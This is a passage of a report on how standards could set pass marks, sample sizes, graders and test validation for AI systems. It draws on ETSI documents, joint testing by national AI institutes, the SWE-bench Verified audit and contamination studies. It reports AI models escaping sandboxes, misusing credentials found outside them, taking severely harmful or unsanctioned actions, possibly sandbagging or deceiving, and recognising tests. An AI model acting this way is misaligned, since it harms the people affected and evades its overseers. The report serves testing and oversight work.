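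Both versions narrow what a pass means. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which tests defences against agents that cheat on coding benchmarks, likewise limits its conclusions to the tasks, settings and attack budgets it tested. A committee could require both tests and report the results separately, using the list to compare products and the limited attacker to find weaknesses that the list misses. A certificate could then state which attacks and how much effort the agent had resisted, but it could not establish the general resistance to adversarial attacks that provision 5.1.2-2 appears to require.

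## Setting the pass mark and the number of trials

A committee that writes a maximum rate into a clause, such as "no more than 0.5% of outputs", must also decide how many outputs a laboratory has to check and how sure the laboratory must be before it records a pass.

### Why one run is rarely enough

Protocol tests mostly avoid this problem because a terminal that sends the TIMEOUT message once will normally send it again, so a second run adds little.

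A model that draws its words at random can respond differently each time it is given the same task, so the laboratory needs to estimate its failure rate. This is the share of runs that would fail if testing continued forever with the tasks and settings in the standard. The laboratory can only estimate it from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is 1 in 200, there is a 37% chance that 200 runs will contain no failures, and it takes 598 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

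A laboratory can use the number of failures in a test to calculate a confidence bound on the true failure rate. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a test would produce this few failures or fewer only 5% of the time. Such a result would be even less likely at any higher rate, so the laboratory can reasonably rule those rates out. The lower 95% bound is the rate at which a test would produce this many failures or more only 5% of the time, and the laboratory can rule out lower rates for the same reason. The 95% describes the method rather than the particular product, meaning that over many tests, an upper bound calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

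A laboratory can make two kinds of mistake. In a wrong pass, it passes a system whose true rate is above the limit, and users bear the cost. In a wrong fail, it fails a system whose true rate is below the limit, and the supplier bears the cost. A simple rule controls both:

- if the upper bound is below the limit, the verdict is pass;
- if the lower bound is above the limit, the verdict is fail;
- otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

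With 95% bounds, each kind of mistake has at most a 5% chance of happening in any one test. In ETSI's protocol tests, "inconclusive" usually means the starting conditions weren't met. Here it means the laboratory needs more data, even if the test ran perfectly.

The rule also removes the supplier's incentive to ask for a short test. Suppose a laboratory passes any product whose observed failure rate is below a limit of 0.5%. A product with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and so passing. Under the three-way rule, the same product could not pass on 100 runs, because even with no failures the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3%.

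A small number of runs can still be enough to fail a model. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. If the runs were independent, the lower and upper bounds on the rate are about 11% and 34%, so the model would have failed any limit below 11% under those test conditions.

### ETSI's leaking assistant

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), the specification for assessing AI systems after release, includes a worked example with a pass mark. A fictional company, ACME, has an assistant that reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. The main risk is that it will put names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs. ACME scans for these every week and whenever it deploys a new version. The limit for outputs and log entries containing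 such details is 0.5%. In the sample report for July 2025, the measured rate is 0.3%, the status is "pass" and the system is "conformant".

The sample report doesn't give the number of outputs, which the verdict depends on. If ACME found three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the upper bound is about 0.77% and the lower bound about 0.08%. The limit lies between them, so the verdict should be inconclusive. With 1,000 outputs, the assistant could pass with at most one leak and would fail with ten or more.

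At the same observed rate, ACME would need about 3,700 outputs. Eleven leaks in 3,700 give an upper bound of 0.49%, just under the limit. With no leaks, 598 outputs would be enough.

A supplier planning a test should also allow for bad luck. If the assistant's true leak rate is 0.3%, a sample of 3,700 outputs might contain 11 leaks or 14, and the assistant would pass only about 57% of the time. ACME would need about 9,000 outputs for a 90% chance of passing. Suppliers whose rate is far below the limit need much smaller samples, so suppliers have a reason to improve the product.

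ETSI's verdict would be justified if ACME scanned everything the assistant produced in July, because 0.3% would then be the actual rate of detected leaks for that month, with no sampling error. But the inputs in the example include sampled outputs, and a customer mostly wants to know what the leak rate will be after July.

The example illustrates the process and isn't binding. In the main text, ETSI requires assessors to identify known sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system, and recommends that they quantify the variation, for instance with confidence intervals. A committee could make this recommendation mandatory by changing "should" to "shall", and could also require assessors to state the number of outputs next to every percentage.

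### What the detector misses

The requirement in ETSI's example bans all readable personal data from answers and logs, but the test's limit is 0.5%. ETSI says that zero is often impractical because detection tools can raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineering team documented a rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. The first reason allows for measurement error and the second accepts that some customers' data will leak, but a reader can't tell how much of the 0.5% is for each.

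False alarms are fairly easy to deal with. If the scanner flags three outputs in 1,000, a person can read all three. Finding missed leaks is harder, because somebody would have to read the other 997.

Suppose the scanner misses a fifth of leaks. To show that the real rate is below 0.5%, ACME now has to show that the detected rate is below 0.4%, so it needs 748 clean outputs instead of 598. At an observed rate of 0.3%, the sample has to grow from about 3,700 to about 11,300 outputs, because the observed rate is now closer to the limit. Three detected leaks in 1,000 outputs would leave an upper bound of about 0.97% on the real rate.

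ETSI's example defines the metric as the proportion of outputs and log entries with *detected* personal data, so a worse scanner makes it easier for the assistant to pass. A scanner that never found anything would give any assistant a perfect score. To prevent this, the laboratory can plant known leaks in a set of test outputs and count how many the scanner catches. This count gives only an estimate of the scanner's true detection rate, which could be as low as 75% if the scanner catches 160 of 200 planted leaks.

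The clause should also specify whether a trial is a reply, a log entry or a whole support ticket. ETSI's metric combines outputs and log entries in one percentage. If the assistant writes ten harmless log entries for every reply, the same number of leaky replies produces a much lower rate than if only replies were counted.

### Zero failures and rare catastrophes

For a test with no failures, the arithmetic is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To bring this down to 5%, the laboratory needs

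n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small limits this is close to 3/p, so a quick estimate is three divided by the limit.

| Limit | Runs without a failure, 95% confidence | Runs without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

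Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more runs, while each tenfold cut in the limit requires ten times as many. A single failure also adds substantially to the number of runs needed. At a limit of 1 in 1,000, a laboratory that sees one failure needs about 4,740 runs in total to pass at 95% confidence.

The first two rows are practical for most products. If an agent takes ten minutes per run, 2,995 runs take about three weeks on one machine. The last row would take about 57 years, or three weeks on a thousand machines. One in a million may still be too high a rate for a very serious harm. If customers start ten million agent tasks a day, a model that fails at that rate fails ten times a day. A clause that allowed a catastrophe in at most one run in a billion would be clear, but a laboratory would need three billion clean runs to pass any product.

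Developers have more data than any laboratory because they can monitor models in use. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that some unwanted behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model responses). It found no cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or long-term strategic deception. Finding no cases in millions of monitored completions could in principle support a limit as low as one in a million. But deception is by nature hard to detect, and if monitoring caught only one case in a hundred, the company would need a hundred times as many completions to support the same limit.

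A confidence bound also doesn't allow for transcripts that a search overlooks, because the formula assumes that the sample comes from the whole population. In its first search for the four cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked, in which Claude also had access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged, and found no further incidents as severe as the four.

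Four in 481 million would be a misleading failure rate, though, because the model presumably had no chance to attack a real company in most of those transcripts. The denominator should be the number of runs in which it could have done so. Similarly, a laboratory learns nothing about key B from a run in which the agent never opened the notes file.

Laboratories can demonstrate very low rates by testing barriers separately. If a model attempts a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, the combined rate is below 1 in 1,000,000. Showing this would take about 6,000 clean trials, divided between the model and the monitor, instead of three million. But the two rates can be multiplied only if the monitor is as reliable on the attempts the model actually makes as it was in testing. An unusual document that misleads the model may well mislead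 a monitor built on a similar model, and the combined rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000. Laboratories can also count less serious behaviour that tends to come before a catastrophe, such as leaving a sandbox, but they then need separate evidence of how often that behaviour leads to a catastrophe.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

All these figures assume independent trials, and a laboratory can easily break that assumption without noticing. Suppose it writes 100 prompts and runs each ten times with no failures. If it counts these as 1,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. But if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, repeating a prompt adds almost no information. The laboratory has then effectively tested 100 situations, and the bound is about 3%.

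Repeated runs help measure behaviour in one situation. Anthropic tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulated replication of its incident with Mythos 5. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, the rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to roughly 31–33%. More runs would make these percentages more precise, but they would still describe one scenario, so a customer whose agent processes invoices could not use them as a failure rate.

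*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some instructions in Siren, Anthropic's sandbox test, gave models wide powers over the computer they were working on, or asked for a thorough search with an account of each check. Removing these instructions reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most six points. Runs that share an influential instruction will therefore tend to pass or fail together.

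Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, but they use only 26 sandboxes. Faisal reports that with three safeguards combined, five of the six models never misused what they found outside the sandbox. If all 1,700 scenarios count as independent trials, the upper bound on the misuse rate for each of these five models is 0.18%. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the sandbox, there would be only 26 independent trials and the bound would be about 11%. The correct bound is between these two figures, because the scenarios also differ in their tasks and temptations.

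Statisticians correct for correlation between trials in the same group by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation. The result is the equivalent number of independent trials. Siren has about 65 scenarios per sandbox, so a correlation of 0.1 would make its 1,700 scenarios equivalent to about 230 independent ones and raise the bound to roughly 1.3%. The laboratory can estimate the correlation from its own results if they include enough failures. If there are none, it has to assume a value.

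A test specification should therefore fix the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs, and define how the laboratory chooses the scenarios. Given a fixed budget, new scenarios are usually more useful than repeats. Ideally the laboratory would draw scenarios at random from a description of the product's normal work, because a failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. For example, a rate measured on Siren's tempting scenarios is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

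### The sandbox figures

The sandbox test that Pogorelec reported, on the use of outside credentials or files, is closer to the credential clause than Siren is. Faisal gives rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, along with those for Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5, and says the test has more than 1,800 scenarios. The table applies the three-way rule with an invented limit of 4%, generously assuming 1,800 independent scenarios.

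| Model | Observed rate | Lower and upper 95% bounds | Verdict at a 4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.5% and 3.9% | Pass |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6% and 4.1% | Inconclusive |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.3% and 6.0% | Fail |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 37% and 41% | Fail |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 get different verdicts, but the test provides almost no evidence that they behave differently. The gap between them is about four scenarios in 1,800. To tell 3.1% from 3.3% reliably, a laboratory would need roughly 120,000 trials per model. That number gives a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. Telling 3.1% from 39% takes only about 20 trials per model.

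Running both models on the same scenarios can reduce the larger number, because the laboratory can then compare them scenario by scenario and ignore differences in difficulty. Even so, customers should not choose between two products on a gap this small. Any limit will sometimes produce different verdicts for similar products. Opus 5.5 would have a good chance of passing a longer test if its true rate is 3.3%.

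The definition of a failure can matter more than the sample size. In Siren, the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, according to Faisal, but their rate of misaligned use, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, was 0.6% to 1.6%. With a 5% limit, all these models would fail on the first measure but pass on the second. O’Rahilly and Kaviani report both measures, which is sensible for research, but a conformance clause has to specify one before the test begins.

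### Testing until something passes

The 5% chance of a wrong pass applies to one test. A supplier whose product is just above the limit could keep paying for tests until it passed. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one pass could be as high as 51%. The same problem can arise without any bad intent. With the weekly checks in ETSI's example, the chance of at least one wrong pass over a year of 52 separate samples could reach 93%.

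An inconclusive verdict creates a milder version of the same problem. A laboratory that keeps adding runs, recalculates the bound after every batch and stops as soon as the product passes raises the risk of a wrong pass above 5%. The standard can prevent this by dividing the 5% between a fixed number of stages. With two stages at 2.5% each, a product with a 0.5% limit would need 736 clean outputs to pass at the first stage, instead of 598 with a single stage. The laboratory should record the plan before testing starts, and the supplier should have to disclose every earlier attempt on the same version.

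### Who justifies the limit

Statistics can establish whether a product is below 0.5%, but not whether 0.5% is acceptable. ETSI requires the limit to be justified by the product's intended use and operating environment, with a reference to its risk classification. The only justification in the leak example is a statement that ACME's engineers documented the risk as acceptable.

A proper justification would start with how many outputs the assistant writes. A leak rate of 0.5% means 100 leaks a week if it writes 20,000 outputs a week, but only one if it writes 200. The justification would also consider what leaks and to whom, since a customer's name in an internal log is much less serious than a phone number sent to a stranger.

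ETSI's second example, a demand forecasting system for a retailer, has a slightly better basis. ACME's team monitors an index of how far current data has moved from the training data, and sets the limit at 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 show a major change, so an outsider can at least see that the limit is towards the upper end of the moderate range. The retailer also bears most of the cost of bad forecasts, so it has a reason to object during the negotiation if the limit is too loose. The people whose phone numbers leak from a support assistant are not in a position to do that.

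Frontier developers sometimes don't publish a limit. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model. In a trial on biological threats, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". An assessor can check the measurement, but can't check the decision unless the developer sets that number in advance.

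A standards committee probably shouldn't choose every limit itself. It has the expertise to set the confidence level, the verdict rule and the sampling method, which can be the same for many products. If the harm falls mainly on the customer, the supplier and customer can agree on a limit in their contract. If it falls on other people, a regulator has a better claim to set the limit than the company that wants to pass, and the regulator should publish its reasons before the tests begin.

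The limit should not depend on how many runs a laboratory can afford. Suppose a regulator concludes that a harm is tolerable in at most one run in a million, but the laboratory can pay for only 3,000 runs. Keeping that limit, reporting the bound that 3,000 runs can support, and requiring other evidence to cover the gap would be more honest than writing 1 in 1,000 into the standard and calling the result a pass.

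## Judging outputs when no specification lists the right answer

To count failures, a laboratory needs a way to decide whether each output is correct. Software testers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of making that decision the test oracle problem. For the terminal with two timers, the oracle is the specification, which requires a TIMEOUT message when T3 runs out. But a safety standard might require a model to refuse to help with fraud, and a user might ask the model to make an email to bank customers sound more urgent. The standard can't list the correct reply to every such request, and two careful readers might disagree about whether a particular reply helped with fraud.

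ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025) explains why this problem is common with learned systems. Developers turn to machine learning when a task, such as recognising objects in road traffic, is too large or complex to specify in full. Without a complete specification, testers lack an objective basis for deciding what the system should have done.

### ETSI's guidance on learned systems

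TR 103 910 is a guide with no binding requirements. Fraunhofer FOKUS wrote it with the University of Göttingen and the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, according to Fraunhofer's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*.

The guide calls anything a tester examines a "test item", including specifications and plans, data, the software used for training, the model, and the complete system around it. This breadth suits learned models, because a fault can start as a wrong label in the training data and become visible only in the finished product. ETSI lists seven quality criteria: relevance to the task, correctness, robustness, avoidance of unwanted bias, information security, safeguards against exploitation, and explainability. It considers relevance and explainability partly subjective, so people who know the model and its purpose have to judge them. The guide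 also describes eleven test methods, from reviews to adversarial attacks.

ETSI argues that testers of a learned system should weight each test by how often its situation occurs in use, rather than rely on the share of failed tests. Suppose an invoice agent passes all 50 tests on ordinary invoices and fails 10 of 50 on foreign-currency invoices. The raw failure rate is 10%, but if only 1% of real invoices are in foreign currencies, the weighted rate is 0.2%. Weighting makes sense for accidental errors but would be misleading for attacks, because an attacker who knows about the weakness will send foreign-currency invoices on purpose.

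The guide focuses on supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without such answers) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with rewards). Developers of general-purpose models use related techniques, so much of the advice on data, training software and monitoring also applies to their work. The advice on judging outputs applies less well because the guide's typical measures, such as accuracy or the BLEU score for comparing a text with a reference version, need a known right answer. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as a subtle change to an input that causes an incorrect prediction. This definition fits attacks on an image classifier better than attacks in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. ISO/IEC's series *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* has separate parts for red teaming,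 in which testers play the attacker, and for generative systems that respond to prompts.

### Exact checks and relations between outputs

The most reliable way to avoid the oracle problem is to write requirements whose violation leaves a trace that a program can detect. In the credential test, a short program can check the log for the arrival of a forbidden key. The check needs almost no computation, gives the same answer every time and is open to inspection. It suits harms that are events, such as sending a file or making a payment. But a reply that explains how to make a poison leaves no such trace. A program could search for banned words, but it would flag a safety leaflet and miss a paraphrase.

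Metamorphic testing checks whether a change to the input has the expected effect on the output, so the tester does not need to know the right answer. For example, the agent's total should stay the same if the tester shuffles the order of the invoices.

Someone still has to specify correct behaviour by choosing the relation, though, and can get it wrong. ETSI gives the example of a model that recognises handwritten digits, and suggests that flipping an image horizontally or vertically should not change the predicted digit. But a 6 flipped both ways is a 9, so a model that followed this rule would have to label both digits the same.

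A safety standard could use translation as a metamorphic relation by requiring a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in English to refuse in French too. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by government AI institutes in which models sometimes refused in one of these languages and complied in the other, though neither language consistently drew more refusals. A metamorphic test would catch this inconsistency, but it would pass a model that wrote the fraudulent email in both languages. Replies vary from run to run, so the tester would need to compare refusal rates, and would also need a way to recognise a refusal.

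ETSI also describes differential testing, which compares two programs that should give the same result. A company could use it when moving a model to new software. If both programs share an error, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Human graders

People can judge context that a program can't, and can notice when an agent claims to refuse a task while carrying it out. But at five minutes per output, one person would need about 250 hours to grade the 2,995 runs that support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

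Human annotators also disagree. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. All the tasks concerned fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Annotators read the record of each run and differed over whether some tasks were malicious, whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators forced borderline cases into pass or fail, while others more readily marked them "not applicable".

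The institutes discussed such cases during the exercise and recommend agreeing on criteria for ambiguous tasks before grading begins. A committee could put these criteria in the test purpose. "The agent handles personal data appropriately" leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate, but the grader can check "the agent sends the patient's name only to the doctor named in the task" just by reading the record.

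### Grader models

A grader model is a language model that reads the record of a run and gives a verdict. It can grade thousands of runs overnight. In the joint exercise, two grader models assessed the same runs as the human annotators. Depending on the language, the first model's verdicts differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the second's on 23% to 41%. The second model was smaller, and its developer claimed support only for English. Newer models may well do better.

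Some of the errors were basic. The graders classed a task to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one as benign. In another case, a grader recognised that the agent had begun a task but still recorded an outright refusal. Other disagreements came from unclear rules. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans recorded a fail for partial compliance, while some graders recorded a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

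The grader models were usually more lenient than the humans, but both models were stricter in Mandarin. In Farsi, the smaller grader was mostly too lenient on fraud and more often too strict on sensitive information. A correction based on one set of tasks may therefore make results worse on another.

Better instructions should help grader models. The original prompt asked them to identify the type of scenario before judging it, although the testers already knew the type. France's institute left this step out of its version, which removed one opportunity for error. A standard that allows grader models should specify the model version and the prompt, since changing either can change the verdict.

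### How grader errors change a failure rate

Suppose a grader misses 30% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs. The table shows what it would report on 1,000 outputs from four products.

| Real failures | Failures caught | Good outputs flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 15 | 36.5% |
| 90 | 63 | 27 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 7 | 30 | 3.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 3.0% |

The grader makes the worst product look better than it is and the safest ones look worse. A product with a true failure rate of 1% would fail a 2% limit, because the grader would flag 37 of its 1,000 outputs, and the lower confidence bound on that rate is about 2.8%. The measured failure rate is almost four times the true one, even though the grader judges 967 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, an agreement rate of nearly 97%.

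If the laboratory knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the third product, this gives a true failure rate of (0.037 − 0.03) / 0.67, or about 1%. This estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 2%, the same measurement would imply a true failure rate of 2.5%, and if it were 3.5%, the true failure rate would be 0.3%. Estimating a false alarm rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 good outputs that people have checked.

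As with the scanner for leaked personal data, a person can usually save work by reading only the flagged outputs, here 37 instead of 1,000, and using planted examples to estimate how many failures were missed. A test specification should therefore require separate miss and false alarm rates for each type of task, instead of a single agreement figure.

### Coverage without a list of clauses

A protocol standard gives test writers a finite list of clauses, states and messages to cover, but no comparable list exists of everything a user might ask a general-purpose model.

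One substitute is neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's internal units that a set of tests activates. It gives a definite percentage, but ETSI cites research by Dong and colleagues that found only a limited correlation between several kinds of neuron coverage and robustness. A test can also activate a unit without anyone checking whether the resulting answer was safe.

A more practical method divides the possible inputs by their features. For the credential test, a committee might list ten types of task, nine languages, five places to leave the forbidden key, four sets of tools and three levels of pressure on the agent. This gives 5,400 combinations. Many software faults come from two features interacting, so pairwise testing aims to include every pair of values at least once. That would take roughly 90 tests here. The committee could publish a table of the pairs, much as ETSI's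 requirements catalogue shows which requirements have tests.

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three features are combined, such as a particular language, tool and deadline. It also misses any feature that nobody thought to list.

Testers can also focus on the situations with the worst consequences, or use a search program that keeps altering inputs to find failures. Both are good ways to find problems, but neither shows how much remains untested. A certificate should describe the situations the laboratory tested, and should include a claim such as "90% coverage" only if it explains what the 90% is a share of.

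A test's name can suggest that the test covers more than it does. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark that tests whether AI models can solve real software engineering problems. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that it focuses on simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects, all in Python. A high score is therefore weak evidence of ability in other kinds of programming.

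### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had a more serious problem with its oracle. In each task, the model must fix a bug, given a real bug report and the project's code. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works. These tests appear to provide an exact check without a human or model grader.

The benchmark had also been through careful review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific, and many of its bug reports too vague. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had three developers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the total number of developers at 93 and mentions Epoch's earlier estimate that 5–10% of those 500 problems contained errors.

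OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description.

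OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500, well above Epoch's estimate.

The tests came from the same code changes as the original human fixes, so they presumably accepted those fixes. Each problem therefore had at least one passing solution, but the tests might still have rejected a different correct one. ETSI's level 2 has a similar weakness because it requires only one product.

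Some models had also been trained on the answers. OpenAI found that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model could therefore pass the faulty test through memorization, while a good programmer working from the description could fail it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

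### Validating an AI test suite

A committee could adapt ETSI's three validation levels to find faults like these before it publishes a suite.

| Level | What an AI test suite would need | Faults this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every task runs, a known good solution passes, and an agent that does nothing does not pass | Missing files, broken tools |
| 2 | A laboratory runs the suite on at least one AI system, and people read a sample of passes and fails | Ambiguous tasks, grader errors |
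| 3 | Several laboratories run it on several systems, some with planted faults | Tests that suit one product, missed failures, disagreement between laboratories |

Level 1 has to be stricter than ETSI's, which requires only that the code compiles. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they don't run reliably on its machines. The AI institutes' joint exercise had similar trouble in its cybersecurity tests. One task told agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed every time. The agent had tried to download a file, but its virtual machine couldn't find the website, although a tester could open the file in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts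 might have failed anyway, but a laboratory that looked only at the scores would have attributed them all to the models.

Reading the records at level 2 would reveal many such problems. To catch tests that reject correct work, the committee should also ask several people to complete each task independently and check that the suite passes all their solutions. At least one of them would probably have chosen a name other than "get_annotation".

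Planted faults can show whether a suite makes the opposite error and passes unsafe systems. An engineer could train a copy of a model to use any password it finds when a deadline is close, or switch off one filter in the software around it. The laboratories would then run the suite without knowing which systems had faults. If they caught all of 20 independent faults, the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection rate would be 86% for faults of that kind. Naturally occurring faults may be subtler, so this figure could be too high for them. At a minimum, the people who write the tests should not also plant the faults, because they may overlook the same problems in both tasks.

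### Agreement between laboratories

National AI institutes already work together in ways that could support level 3. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues report on the third, which had nine participants, including the European Commission.

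The third exercise shows how to share the work, but it gives little evidence of whether laboratories working independently would reach the same verdict. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, then sent the records to the other institutes, which mostly graded those in their own languages. In the cybersecurity tests, British, European and Australian teams started from a common set-up, and each then varied different settings. The published comparisons are therefore mostly between languages, models and settings.

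A few results suggest that agreement would be hard to achieve. The Canadian and French appendices report pass rates of 57% and 60% for the same agent in English, without explaining the gap. On a cybersecurity benchmark, two models attempted each of 79 tasks ten times. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of the tasks, and the other did so on 57%. Two laboratories that ran each of the tasks with mixed results once would often get different results, even if neither made a mistake. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

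*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a workshop report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists reproducibility standards among the priorities and gaps in testing models. Singapore's institute has since run a smaller exercise with a partner, partly to study why automated and human evaluations differ. *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes that exercise.

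A committee could measure agreement in two stages. It would first send the same run records to several laboratories, so that any disagreement could come only from the grading. Each laboratory would then run the suite on the same system, where results could also differ because of set-up or chance. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, and a fuller IXIT could reduce differences in set-up. But if the laboratories disagreed when grading the same records, the committee would have to rewrite the clause or the grading instructions.

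## When the model has seen the test or recognises it

Anyone can download ETSI's test specifications, so a manufacturer can run the tests before going to a laboratory. If its GeoNetworking unit fails a test because it accepts packets with the wrong version number, a programmer can add a line of code that checks the number, then run the test again. The new check applies to every packet the unit receives, including those outside the test. A manufacturer that tunes its product until it passes has therefore usually made it conform to the standard.

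A developer who tunes a model doesn't write the rule it follows, and many rules can fit the same training examples. Suppose an agent fails CRED-01, the test with a forbidden key in a notes file, and its developer then trains it on thousands of similar invoice tasks. The agent may learn to use only the credentials on its list, or it may learn only to ignore keys in notes files. Either way, it would pass the test.

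A model can also recognise a test it has never seen, from cues such as a conveniently placed password, and behave differently as a result. Keeping a test secret helps prevent models from being trained on it but does much less to prevent them from recognising it.

### Training on the test items

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured its effect on Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They split MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems, in half, trained the model on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both. Accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves. On TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at 28–30%.

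The model's score rose as much on the unseen half as on the half used for training, so a tester who had kept those 125 problems secret would still have recorded an inflated score. However, the comparison with TrueDetective is weak. Random guessing gives about 24% there, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any real improvement to show. The result also varied between benchmarks. When the researchers trained the model on reworded items from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, its accuracy on a different programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%, so it had apparently learned something more widely useful.

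Smaller amounts of contamination also had an effect. The researchers mixed four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR problems into 10,000 training examples. They based the rate of copies per problem on what they had found in Olmo's real data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the unseen problems than the same models trained on clean data.

A supplier can contaminate a model this way without meaning to. The Frontier Model Forum lists data decontamination, the removal of test items from training data, among the practices that make model comparisons more accurate. But when Spiesberger and colleagues tried published decontamination methods on the reworded duplicates they had found, the best one removed only 6.5%. A supplier's honest statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test items, or reworded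 copies of them.

Other experiments gave mixed results. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that even one copy of a mathematics test sharply improved small models' results, but the gain was fragile and depended on sampling settings and solution length. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), however, found that after reinforcement learning some of the gain carried over to other benchmarks.

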